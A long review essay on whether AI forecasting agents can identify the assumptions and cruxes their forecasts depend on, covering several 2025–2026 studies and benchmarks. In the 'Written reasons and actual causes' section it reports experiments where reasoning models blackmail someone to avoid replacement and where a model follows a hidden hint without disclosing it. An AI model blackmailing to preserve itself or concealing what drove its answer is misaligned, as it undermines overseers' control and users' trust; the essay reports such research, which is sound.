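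All the main questions had already resolved, so, as is usual with pastcasting, the models might have seen the outcomes in training. The researchers chose windows after the models' official training cutoffs, or after their release dates where the developer gave no cutoff, but these dates are not fully reliable. Even one article about the Louvre arrests in the training data would have shown a model exactly what to ask. Running the test on open markets would remove this risk and let researchers include the newest models.

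Live markets would still leave out many of the assumptions behind long-range forecasts. An agent's forecast of a recession two years away may depend on how long interest rates take to affect hiring, and no event in the next 30 days will settle that. Traders may also react to something the agent had already taken into account, or ignore the assumption its forecast depends on most. To find a model's cruxes, researchers have to look at the model's forecasts instead of the market's, for instance by running the model on the same question several times and seeing where the runs differ.

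## Whether models can name the assumptions their own forecasts turn on

Asking a model for its key assumptions takes one request, while running it many times and comparing the results can take hundreds. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether asking the model finds the same assumptions as comparing its runs. The paper defines a crux as a sub-question on which a model's rollouts (complete, independent runs on a question) disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Unlike CruxBench, the paper's method needs neither a market price nor a resolved question.

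Suppose an agent forecasts the chance of a US recession ten times. In six rollouts it concludes that banks are tightening their lending, and these forecasts average 38%. In the other four it concludes that lending is easing, and these average 18%. The overall average is 30%, and whether banks are tightening is a crux.

A question can have a high value of information without being a crux in this sense. If all ten rollouts give a 50% chance that employers will cut jobs, Reber and colleagues would not count that question as a crux, however much the agent would learn from the answer. They would count a detail on which the rollouts disagree, even if it barely changed the forecast, as long as the model comparing the rollouts judged that it could matter.

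### Premises that every rollout shares

Comparing rollouts reveals only their differences, so it misses any premise they all share, even a wrong one. If all ten recession forecasts assume that the Federal Reserve will cut rates in the spring, and it doesn't, the list of cruxes will omit the assumption that caused the most error.

One rollout that Reber and colleagues publish shows how bad such a premise could be. On 1 March 2026, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, forecast whether the owner of Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before 1 May. In one step, it started from a probability of 46%, updated on nine pieces of evidence and arrived at 8%. Two of the nine stated that Frontier had not filed as of 1 May, which was still two months away. Without those two, the same arithmetic gives 83%, which would not have been a good forecast either, because the troubles of rival airlines appear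 three times in the remaining evidence. The rollout's final forecast was 10%. If all the other rollouts on this question made the same mistake, contrasting them would not expose it, but anyone who read one closely could spot it.

Adding rollouts from other companies' models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Some correlation is unavoidable, because any two forecasters who think an event unlikely will both make a large error if it happens, even if their reasons differ. But shared false premises could account for much of a correlation this high.

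### Three ways to find cruxes

Reber and colleagues compared three procedures. The first, which takes the least compute, asks a model which facts forecasters will disagree on before it sees any rollouts. The second picks one finished rollout at random and has a model list the factual premises that the rollout's forecast depends on. The third, which takes the most compute, generates many rollouts, shows them to a model two at a time, and has it list the factual questions on which the two take opposite sides. Nine rollouts make 36 pairs, and thirty make 435.

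In all three, a crux is a yes-or-no question with two contradictory answers. The instructions for reading rollouts require a crux to concern facts about the world, and they exclude the main question and differences in reasoning method.

The researchers applied the procedures to 59 games in the 2026 US college basketball tournament and 15 events from Metaculus. All the forecasts predate the outcomes.

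For the basketball games, GPT-5.4 nano made the forecasts, named cruxes in advance and extracted cruxes from the rollouts. GPT-5.4 mini did all the web searching and wrote three scouting reports on each team, one in the style of a traditional analyst, one in the style of a statistician and one about tactics. Each rollout used one report per team, so the nine possible pairings gave nine rollouts per game. GPT-5.4 nano had all six reports when it named cruxes in advance.

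The Metaculus events ranged from German state elections to whether a painting would sell for $100 million at auction. GPT-5 nano made 30 rollouts per event (29 for one event), each with its own web searches, and GPT-5.4 mini extracted the cruxes from the rollouts. GPT-5.4, which costs about 40 times as much per token as GPT-5 nano, named the cruxes in advance, but it was given only the question text, without the search results.

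The researchers left every model's reasoning setting at the provider's default. All these models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, and most are much smaller. The paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 only as an illustration. It made 30 forecasts of whether prices for top AI models would halve by the end of 2027, and comparing those forecasts in pairs produced 86 distinct cruxes.

### Deciding when two cruxes match

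Two models may word the same crux very differently, so the researchers needed a way to tell whether a crux named in advance was the same as one discovered in the rollouts. They used a reranker, a model built to score how well one text matches another, to judge whether resolving one crux would necessarily resolve the other. This took an estimated 86 times less compute than using a general language model.

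For each game or event, the researchers drew 25 cruxes at random from those named in advance and 25 from those discovered by contrasting rollouts. They grouped all 50 by similarity, starting with each crux in its own group, repeatedly merging the two most similar groups, and stopping at the grouping that stayed stable over the widest range of similarity. This produced about 20 groups per basketball game and five per Metaculus event. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists.

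On its own, the overlap is misleading because it depends heavily on the sizes of the groups. A crux that matches nothing forms a group of one, which can never contain both lists. A large group will almost always contain both, even if the lists have little in common. To correct for this, the researchers kept the groups as they were and shuffled the labels that recorded which list each crux came from. With 25 cruxes from each list, a group of c cruxes gets both labels with probability

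P(c) = 1 − 2 × C(25, c) / C(50, c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. The probability is 0 for a group of one, 51% for a group of two, 77% for a group of three and 95% for a group of five. If 50 cruxes form ten groups of five, the baseline is therefore 95%. If they form ten groups of three and twenty single cruxes, it is about 26%.

### What the rollouts disagreed about

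| Source | How the model found the cruxes | Overlap with discovered cruxes | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 basketball games | Named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| 59 basketball games | Read from one rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| 15 Metaculus events | Named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| 15 Metaculus events | Read from one rollout | 48.5% | 44.0% |

In 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events, the cruxes GPT-5.4 named in advance overlapped with the actual cruxes less than shuffled labels would have. In nine games, the two lists had no group in common. The overlap on Metaculus looks fairly high without the baseline, but the groups there were so large that shuffled labels would have overlapped far more.

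For Iowa State's game against Kentucky, one crux named in advance was whether free throws would be decisive. One that emerged from the rollouts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. On the Frontier question, a crux GPT-5.4 named in advance was whether the airline would keep enough cash to avoid bankruptcy. The rollouts also mentioned cash, but added a rival airline's bankruptcy and a risk score calculated from Frontier's accounts.

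Reber and colleagues write that the models do worse than a random shuffle, but the shuffle sets a higher baseline than random guessing would. After shuffling, about half the cruxes labelled "named in advance" are really discovered ones, so the baseline is the overlap we would expect if both lists were samples from the same source. A model that named only irrelevant questions would score close to zero. The models' overlap was about a third of the baseline in the games and more than half of it in the events.

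Reading a single rollout worked better than naming cruxes in advance. To score it fairly, the researchers first removed the discovered cruxes that came from that same rollout. Against this reduced list, cruxes from one rollout fell 6 points below the baseline in the games, while those named in advance fell 27 points below. A single rollout gave only about 12 cruxes per game, but these matched 29% of the discovered cruxes, compared with 26% for 25 cruxes named in advance. A random sample as large as the rollout's list would have matched 38%.

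In the Metaculus events, one rollout did as well as a random sample of the discovered cruxes. But each event had only about five broad groups, so the test could hardly distinguish a good list from a mediocre one.

The comparison is also slightly biased against single-rollout readings. A model reading one rollout is told to list the premises its forecast depends on, whether or not other rollouts share them, so a premise that all nine rollouts share counts as a miss even if the model is correct to list it.

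Nine rollouts probably don't reveal all of a game's cruxes. The typical number of distinct cruxes grew from 4 with two rollouts to 28 with nine, without levelling off. Comparing all 36 pairs of rollouts costs an estimated six to eight cents per game, not counting the rollouts themselves, so someone with an important decision could easily afford to run more.

### Vagueness, strictness and other models

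Vague wording doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, though it may have kept the reranker from matching some correct cruxes. In the games, 91% of the discovered cruxes stated a value, such as a team's turnover rate, compared with 32% of those named in advance. When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes, 97% stated a value, but the overlap did not rise, and the gap narrowed from 25 points to 16 only because the baseline fell. Rewriting the discovered cruxes more vaguely didn't close the gap either.

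The researchers also varied how strictly two cruxes had to match. Under the loosest rule, two cruxes match if settling either one would end the same dispute. For example, two forecasters might disagree about future demand for oil because one expects electric cars to take over. A question about electric cars can then match one about oil demand, which the usual rule doesn't allow. The table gives the results of these and other checks on the games.

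| Variation | Overlap | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Strictest matching | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| Loosest matching | 12.8% | 41.2% |
| Only the 29 games whose rollouts disagreed about the winner | 16.0% | 40.5% |
| Request for more specific cruxes | 16.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 32B in all roles | 38.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B in all roles (12 cruxes per list) | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b in all roles (12 cruxes per list) | 11.5% | 18.6% |

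The gap persisted in every variation, but its size is much less certain. When Qwen3 32B extracted the cruxes from the same GPT-5.4 nano forecasts, it found 59 per game instead of 160, and the gap shrank by 11 points. Asking GPT-5.4 for a fresh set of cruxes for the Metaculus events changed the gap by about ten points.

The matching is also hard to check. Reber and colleagues chose the reranker's instructions by comparing its results with a language model's judgments on 2,000 pairs of cruxes, and no human judged any of the pairs. The language model found only 34 matching pairs, and the reranker put the two cruxes in different groups for about a third of those. Only three of the 34 matched a crux named in advance with a discovered one, too few to show how often the method misses the matches that determine the overlap.

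### Whether these are the assumptions that matter

Some of the discovered cruxes look like poor answers to the question a user would ask. For example, whether Iowa State forced 23 turnovers in a past game is a matter of record, but it may have become a crux because one scouting report included it and another did not. The reports also gave different season records for Iowa State, 27–7 and 26–6. A model searching all the reports for uncertain facts had no good reason to list a statistic that anyone could look up. When the researchers had a model write down the evidence behind each crux, a keyword search found a season statistic, rank or record in 75% of the entries for discovered cruxes and 11% of those for cruxes named in advance.

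In the Metaculus events, GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem of too little information. It could not have predicted a disagreement over a news story it had never seen. A fairer test would give it the search results from all the rollouts and then ask where the forecasts would differ.

The way the researchers collected cruxes in advance also makes the models look worse than they might in normal use. They pooled the answers to several prompts, one of which told the model to include factors "you're only 60% sure are important". This gave 63 to 86 cruxes per game, and the researchers drew 25 of them at random. Someone who asks an agent for its key assumptions will probably read only the first few, and the experiment does not show whether a model's top three are better than the rest of its list.

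A bigger problem is that the researchers never tested whether changing the answer to a crux would change the forecast. The extracting model only had to find contradictory facts, and every crux counted equally, whether it would have moved the forecast by thirty points or not at all. Reber and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting cruxes by their value of information. If the cruxes that models fail to anticipate are mostly trivial, the gap matters much less than it appears to.

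Some important disagreements are about how much weight to give the facts. In the published Frontier rollout, GPT-5 nano made three estimates from the same research, each from a different perspective. Two were 8%, and the third, from a contrarian perspective, was 46%. The model cited the airline's poor risk score, its cash and its rival's bankruptcy in all three, and the estimates differed mainly in how much weight it gave each factor. The crux method excludes such differences, although here they account for 38 percentage points.

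Reber and colleagues also did not test whether seeing the discovered cruxes helps people make better decisions. A list of 28 disagreements about a basketball game might overwhelm a reader who would have benefited from three sensible questions.

### Self-knowledge

The experiment gives little evidence that the models lack insight into their own reasoning. In the games, the prompts asked GPT-5.4 nano where "reasonable analysts" would disagree, not about its own forecasts. One of the eleven Metaculus prompts did ask the model to imagine many copies of itself, but GPT-5.4 answered that prompt, while the forecasts came from GPT-5 nano.

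The researchers also swapped the roles of GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3 32B to see whether a model anticipates its own disagreements better than another model's. The advantage was about one percentage point and usually not statistically significant. It may be small because the models are bad at anticipating disagreements in general.

Introspection is a stricter requirement than naming the right assumptions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a model's report about its internal state as introspection only if the report is accurate, changes when the state changes, and could not be inferred from the model's own output. Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. A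 model could correctly list the assumptions its forecasts depend on without introspection, just as an experienced editor can predict what two economists will argue about.

Other experiments suggest that models know little about themselves that an outsider could not learn. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they would behave on a range of tests. When they saw their own past results, their predictions correlated at only 0.19 with their actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting the same models' behaviour from the same results, reached 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Training greatly improved their predictions, but each model learned to predict the other just as well as itself.

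Models seem particularly bad at identifying what would change their own predictions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, to make simple predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns more than $50,000, and then to give the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed each prediction. In the income task, only 36% of these changes reversed the prediction when tested. When the models were not told to keep the change small, 97% worked, but the changes were usually far larger than necessary. Reasoning models were no better. This is a reason to distrust an agent's claim that, for example, it would forecast a recession if unemployment reached 5%.

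The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient. Seeing the explanation reduced their errors by 11% to 37%, depending on the model being explained. However, a model's own explanations were only 2 to 4 percentage points better than those of a different model that had given the same answer, and more reasoning brought little improvement.

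Some explanations were badly misleading. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Across the models, 6% to 15% of explanations led every predicting model to the wrong answer.

### Written reasons and actual causes

Lists of cruxes taken from rollouts have a related weakness. They depend on what the model wrote, and a model may settle on a low probability for one reason but give another. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examined this with four open reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI system can blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. When the researchers removed these sentences and had the models continue many times from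 that point, discarding continuations in which the idea came back, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

An influence can also leave no visible trace. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues told a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. In the cases they studied, the model gave that answer without mentioning the professor. The hint shifted the reasoning slightly at each stage, and the model wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it is reconsidering, 30% less often. If something such as the wording of the question has a similar effect on every rollout of a forecast, comparing the facts stated in the rollouts will not reveal it.

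The steps that decide an answer may be plans or doubts rather than factual claims. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) reran the same kind of DeepSeek model 100 times from each sentence of its solutions to ten hard maths problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Forecasting is different from maths, but choosing which past cases to compare with Frontier is also a kind of planning.

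Researchers can find out which assumptions matter by changing them and running the model again. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a version of this test in which researchers remove one news article at a time from a forecaster's prompt, average three forecasts, and compare the shift with the variation between ordinary reruns. Researchers could test cruxes the same way, by telling the recession agent in some rollouts that banks are tightening their lending and in others that they are easing it, then measuring how much its forecasts differ. They could also test a premise that every rollout shares, but only if someone first thought to question it.

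## What happens to assumptions and conditions during an agent's research

A model asked to list its key assumptions may omit some that its forecast depends on. An agent that researches a question also leaves a record of its searches, the pages it opened, its notes and its final argument. Researchers can read this record from start to finish to find where a condition enters the agent's notes and, sometimes, where it disappears.

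The company FutureSearch built Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2) to produce such records. It has 1,417 yes-or-no questions about the last three months of 2025, on subjects such as regulation, court cases, diplomacy and markets. For each question, FutureSearch saved about 10,000 web pages in advance, or about 15 million in all. Agents search this frozen collection instead of the live web, so they all have the same evidence available, and researchers can rerun the agents months later. In its notes on the dataset, FutureSearch reports that 27.3% of the questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who gave that figure every time would get a Brier score of about 0.198.

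In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues ran four agents on these questions. Three used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, all at high reasoning effort, and the fourth used Grok 4.20 Beta. Each agent had up to ten rounds of searching and reading and received no advice on how to forecast. It typically took five or six minutes and read 5 to 20 pages in full. All four models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026. Newer models cannot be tested fairly on these questions because they may have learned about late 2025 in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, already showed signs of this. Epoch AI now tracks results on a successor, BTF-3, which has 1,907 questions.

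### Separating research from judgment

An agent can forecast badly because it missed an important page or because it misjudged the pages it read. To separate these causes, Liptay and colleagues also had the four models forecast from a prepared research summary for each question, without search tools. Because the models then had the same evidence, differences in score should come from how they used it. The table gives the Brier scores.

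| Model | Own research | Prepared summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 (1,300 questions) | 0.163 |

FutureSearch concludes from this result that Claude does better research and Gemini has better judgment. The scores support the first claim better than the second. Claude did much worse with someone else's research, while the other three models' scores hardly changed. But Gemini's lead over Claude on the prepared summaries is only 0.012, and a longer prompt with forecasting advice improved Gemini's score by the same amount, from 0.141 to 0.129. Gemini was also the best model with that prompt, so its lead may be real, but instructions can matter as much as the choice of model.

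Giving a model fixed evidence also removes some of the judgment from the test. The writer of a research summary has already decided which facts and qualifications to keep, and the model cannot weigh a condition that the summary leaves out. An agent doing its own research also has to use judgment, because what it concludes from one page affects what it looks for next.

### What the better forecaster wrote

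Liptay and colleagues also built a reference forecaster, which averages repeated runs and adds other techniques. On the 1,367 questions that every system completed, it scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Claude Opus 4.6. A plain average of four single-agent runs scored 0.125, so averaging alone accounts for more than a third of the improvement.

To find out what the better forecaster did differently, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro read every final rationale and rank ten features by prominence, using a checklist that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues developed for human forecasters. One feature is the pre-mortem, in which a forecaster supposes that the forecast has turned out wrong and asks why. This is similar to tracing assumptions, since a likely reason for being wrong is that some premise failed. Pre-mortems ranked among the top three features in 37.8% of the reference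 forecaster's rationales, compared with 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.3% for Gemini.

Some of this difference may come from the format of the reference forecaster's answers. Its published rationales include the strongest arguments on each side and the key uncertainties. A rationale with a place for key uncertainties will look more like a pre-mortem than a free-form rationale does, whether or not writing them down improved the forecast.

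The ranking method adds to the problem because it allows only three features in each rationale's top three. "Hunt for info" made the top three in 94.3% of Claude's rationales but only 38.0% of the reference forecaster's, which left more places for other features in the forecaster's rankings. Human experts judged the comparison on "hunt for info" unrealistic because the formats differed, and the researchers left that feature out of their main chart. The pre-mortem percentages still come from the full ranking, which includes it. They show what the better forecaster's rationales emphasised, but they are weak evidence that a pre-mortem would make another agent more accurate.

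### The errors human experts found

Expert forecasters then reviewed 130 of Claude Opus 4.6's forecasts, about half of them its least accurate and the rest its worst relative to the reference forecaster. The experts considered most of them high-quality forecasts that had turned out badly, but found significant reasoning errors in 24. The researchers reran the agent and kept only cases where it made the same error twice.

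Some errors concerned forecasting technique. The agent sometimes argued that an extreme outcome was unlikely, then gave too low a probability to a milder one that would also have counted as a Yes. At other times, it extended a historical rate even though the process behind it had changed. In some cases, it reached a good forecast and then replaced it with a more conservative one. In the remaining errors, the agent misjudged whether political and business leaders would do what they had announced, or missed their main reason for acting.

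For example, Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a recycling and waste bill in 2025 without holding it. The agent gave a 30% chance that the house would pass the bill by the end of the year. Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, which gave the government a reason to want the bill passed. The agent's research missed this because none of its 17 searches mentioned the summit. A second run found information about the summit but misjudged its importance and forecast only 35%. The reference forecaster gave 70%, citing the summit, and the house passed the bill twelve days before the summit opened.

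The 24 errors do not give an overall error rate, because the experts saw only forecasts that had scored badly and would have missed any case where the agent was right for the wrong reason. Hindsight is also harder to remove than the researchers suggest. The reference forecaster they use as a standard did not know the outcomes, but they used the outcomes to choose the questions on which it had beaten Claude. Even if two forecasters were equally good, picking the questions where one did much better would make the other look bad. The cases where the mistake is visible in the agent's own notes are more convincing.

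### The Nigerian university strike

On 13 October 2025, the Academic Staff Union of Universities, which represents Nigerian lecturers, began a two-week warning strike. The forecasting question was whether the union would declare a nationwide strike that began between 15 October and 31 December and lasted at least seven days. The warning strike did not count because it began too early.

The agent, again Claude Opus 4.6, wrongly stated in an early note that the strike had already met the conditions for a Yes. Two turns later, it noticed the start date and began looking for signs of a second strike.

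The union's president, Chris Piwuna, had discussed the next step at a press conference. In its ninth turn, the agent carefully noted from his remarks that the union would meet again after the two weeks and planned stronger action if the government had not addressed its demands by then. Piwuna had said that if the union did embark on the next phase, "it will be total and there will be no going back." In four other notes, the agent observed that the article it had just read did not confirm that an indefinite strike would follow.

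By its final analysis, in turn 13, the agent had dropped the conditions. It wrote that the union's plan was "explicitly" an ultimatum, then a warning strike, then an indefinite strike, and quoted Piwuna's "no going back" as evidence. It mentioned a union meeting, but as a sign of escalation. The agent had noted that local branches voted on whether to suspend or continue the existing strike, and that many wanted to continue, but it now described this as a vote to "continue/escalate". It also listed reasons for doubt, including progress on five of the union's seven demands, but put the probability of a new strike at 72%. A second run gave 75%.

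The reference forecaster gave 30%. It put more weight on the progress in the talks and noted that the union usually allows the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike. The union could also wait without losing face because Nigeria's main labour federation had issued a four-week ultimatum, and universities would soon close for Christmas.

On 22 October the union suspended its strike and gave the government a month. It later denied rumours of a new strike in November, and on 23 December the two sides signed an agreement that included a 40% pay rise. The question resolved No, so the agent's Brier score was 0.52 and the reference forecaster's was 0.09.

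Suppose that any new strike the union declared had a 90% chance of lasting a week. A forecast of 72% then implies an 80% chance that the union would declare one, while a forecast of 30% implies a one-in-three chance. The agent never estimated this probability separately, so a reader of its final answer could not see that it was assuming the union would very probably declare a strike.

The case is somewhat less clear-cut than Liptay and colleagues make it. Piwuna said at the press conference that the union would meet "to decide when to begin" an indefinite strike, which leaves the timing more open than the decision to strike. A single No outcome also doesn't prove that 72% was a bad forecast. The record establishes that the agent wrote down conditions and then argued as if they did not exist, but not that this raised the forecast. The agent may have settled on a high number because it also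 thought the union's history "strongly favors escalation". Rerunning the final analysis with the conditions restored would show whether omitting them changed the forecast.

### Details lost between the page and the report

In *Dr-CiK*, Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026) measured how much useful evidence agents recover during their research. In each of the 279 tasks, the agent has to find information that would help forecast the next values in a series of numbers, such as a household's electricity use. The researchers wrote documents containing this information and mixed them with 25 misleading documents per task, in a shared pool of about 10,000. Because they know what information they planted, they can count how much of it each agent finds.

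Four of the five agents, all using Gemini 3 Flash, recovered less than 5% of the supporting evidence, and more than 70% of the documents they cited were misleading. The fifth, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, recovered 27.9%, but 58% of its citations were to misleading documents. Codex differed from the others in both its model and its software, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

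Codex found about half of the supporting documents, so it lost much of the evidence after reaching the right page. In one task, the documents described a house that stood empty until the end of a renovation and then used more electricity, an increase they called permanent. Codex's report described usage as "rising", with "steady upward momentum". A forecaster who relied on the report would expect usage to keep climbing, but the documents implied it would stay at its new level. As in the strike case, the agent had read the qualification and left it out.

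The percentages probably understate how well the agents did. Codex scored zero on the house, even though it correctly reported that the owner had been away and that usage rose once people moved in. The language model that graded the report gave no credit because, for example, the report included the date when the work ended but not the hour. Leaving out "1:00 AM" lowers the score as much as leaving out "permanent", even though "permanent" matters much more to a forecast.

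Poor research can make a forecast less accurate than no research. A forecaster using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an average error of 0.341 from the numbers alone and 0.253 with the original background information. With one agent's research notes, its error rose to 0.649. With Codex's notes, it was 0.336, almost the same as from the numbers alone.

Agents may also struggle to find evidence about what will happen during the forecast period, such as scheduled maintenance or an announced change of policy. On 80 tasks written by experts, Codex recovered 26% of the evidence about the past but only 16% of the evidence about the forecast period. Evidence about the forecast period cut one forecasting agent's error from 0.362 to 0.260, while evidence about the past cut it only to 0.318. But the experts wrote about periods that were already over, and their evidence for one commodity included roughly where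 its price would end up. Real plans and announcements would rarely help as much.

### Weighing sources that disagree

Newer models still make mistakes with the evidence they find. Wang and colleagues compared forecasts made with and without search by eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. For each FABench question, they averaged the models' Brier scores and compared the average with the score for a constant 50% forecast. With search, the average went from worse than that baseline to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. The researchers then read the agents' records from an earlier run for eight questions.

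One question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight, Gaganyaan G1, by 15 September 2026. When the models could search only an archive of news and Wikipedia, none put the chance above 40%. With filtered web search instead, four put it between 50% and 75%. Two of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, gave more weight to a secondhand social media report of a possible launch window than to a newer statement by the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. There was no launch by the deadline. When the models had both the archive and the web, only two smaller Qwen models stayed above 30%.

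More sources helped in that case, but the models were not generally good at picking the better source. Wang and colleagues looked at 1,308 cases where a model got three different scores using the archive, the web and both together. The forecast using both was the best of the three in 32% of cases, the worst in 32% and in between in 36%. A third independent run with no extra information would do about as well.

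Sometimes all the sources are wrong in the same direction. The models gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. Published forecasts were well above that figure, and models that found more pessimistic forecasts treated them as unlikely extremes. The film took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast.

Eight questions are too few to show which mistakes are most common. Search made forecasts worse on 11 questions, seven of them about finance, so the space launch question may not be typical.

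### How much each article bears on the answer

Reading agents' records by hand is slow. Tao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *PROPHET*, offer a way to calculate how strongly each news article supports the correct answer to a question. They call it the causal intervened likelihood:

CIL = P(Y = y | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = y | do(X = 0))

Here y is the correct answer, and X is 1 if the event in the article happens and 0 otherwise. The word "do" means something from outside makes the event happen or prevents it. A score near 1 means the correct answer depended heavily on the event, a score near 0 means the event made little difference, and a negative score means the event made the correct answer less likely.

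Nobody can rerun history without an event, so Tao and colleagues estimate the two terms from ordinary conditional probabilities. They estimate the chance of the correct answer for every combination of earlier events, then average those estimates, weighting each by how likely its combination is.

Suppose X is progress in the Nigerian talks, and the only earlier event that matters is the union rejecting a government offer, which had a 60% chance of happening. With progress, the chance of no new strike is 60% if the union rejected the offer and 80% if it didn't, for a weighted average of 68%. Without progress, the chances are 30% and 60%, for a weighted average of 42%. An article reporting the progress would score 0.68 − 0.42 = 0.26.

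The method safely assumes that later events cannot cause earlier ones. It also assumes that events more than 30 days apart have no direct effect on each other, which can fail when, for example, a law passed in spring takes effect in autumn. The estimate can also be wrong if something that never appears in the news affects both the event and the outcome. All the probabilities come from a language model, QwQ-32B, so the score reflects that model's estimates of cause and effect.

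Tao and colleagues kept 612 Polymarket questions that had at least one article scoring above 0.7. Each question came with about 560 articles, most of which scored close to zero. Giving a model the 10 or 20 articles that a standard search method ranked highest often did not help. For example, GPT-4o mini's Brier score worsened from 0.243 to between 0.272 and 0.303, depending on the search method. Agents that could search repeatedly did better than the same models without articles in seven of twelve tests. These models date from 2024 and 2025. The newer models tested on FABench all gained from search.

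When Tao and colleagues supplied the 20 highest-scoring articles instead, the average Brier score improved by about 0.08. They take this as evidence that the measure works, but the test is partly circular because the score uses the correct answer. The highest-scoring articles are those that, by QwQ-32B's estimate, favour what actually happened, so choosing them gives the forecaster a hint. Ranking articles by the absolute value of their scores would remove most of this advantage, because swapping Yes and No changes only the sign.

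### Writing the forecast as a calculation

If conditions disappear when an agent turns its notes into an argument, making the agent fill in a form may help. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditForecast, a system that does this. The agent first calculates a base probability, using a simple quantitative model where one exists, and states its assumptions. It then lists factors that the base probability leaves out. For each one, it records the evidence, explains why the base probability does not already include the factor, and chooses a number to multiply the odds by. The odds are p/(1 − p), so a 20% probability means odds of 0.25.

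The multiplier should be the number of times likelier the evidence would be if the answer were Yes than if it were No. With base odds o₀ and multipliers LR₁ to LRₙ, the final odds and probability are

o = o₀ × LR₁ × … × LRₙ and p = o/(1 + o)

Multiplying is correct only if the factors are independent given the outcome, so the agent has to merge factors that share a cause. This should prevent mistakes like the one in the Frontier Airlines forecast, where GPT-5 nano counted rival airlines' troubles three times.

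One question was whether Apple's shares, last priced at $296.71, would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The agent used that price and the usual size of daily price changes to calculate a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. It multiplied the odds by 0.85 because the wider market looked weak, by 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly risen above $300 and fallen back, and by 1.12 because Apple's results were good. This gave odds of 0.229, or a probability of 19%. Three deep-research agents, which plan long searches and write reports, ran at least about twice as many searches and gave 75%, 45% and 43%. The shares closed below $300.

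Cao and colleagues ran the same four systems on 142 Polymarket questions that resolved in May 2026. AuditForecast had the best Brier score, the lowest cost per question and the fewest searches. It used GPT-5.4, at medium reasoning effort by default. Two of the other systems, o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research, use older OpenAI models, so the fairest comparison is with the third, an open-source agent that also used GPT-5.4.

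AuditForecast also beat an ordinary search agent using the same model. The Brier score improved from 0.134 to 0.123 on 562 Polymarket questions, and from 0.103 to 0.087 on 220 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. All of these questions resolved within a week, and many were about whether a price would pass some threshold, which standard formulas handle well. On Polymarket's sports questions, the score improved by only 0.002. AuditForecast might help less with questions that have no standard formula, such as whether a union will call a strike.

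The completed forms also make it easier to see what an agent left out. Cao and colleagues had a language model compare the agent's stock forecasts with what happened afterwards, and the model judged that the agent had included 74% of the important factors it could have known about. For stock forecasts resolving on 22 April 2026, news of a ceasefire involving Iran was a major cause of a rise across the market. The agent's search summaries often mentioned the ceasefire, but the agent listed it as a factor in only about half of those forecasts.

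So an agent can still leave facts from its notes out of the calculation. The form also has no separate place for conditions. In the strike case, the form would have required the agent to put a number on Piwuna's threat, but the agent could still have left out what had to happen before the union carried it out. A field for conditions would be easy to add, and researchers could then check whether the condition had affected the final probability.

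## Three meanings of a conditional prediction

An agent can keep a condition in its notes to the end and still answer the wrong question about it. People ask "If the Federal Reserve makes an emergency rate cut, will there be a recession?" for different reasons. A bond trader waiting for the announcement wants to know how likely a recession is if a cut comes. A Fed official voting on the cut wants to know how it would affect the chance of a recession. Years after a cut and a recession, a historian may ask whether the recession would still have happened if the Fed had left rates alone.

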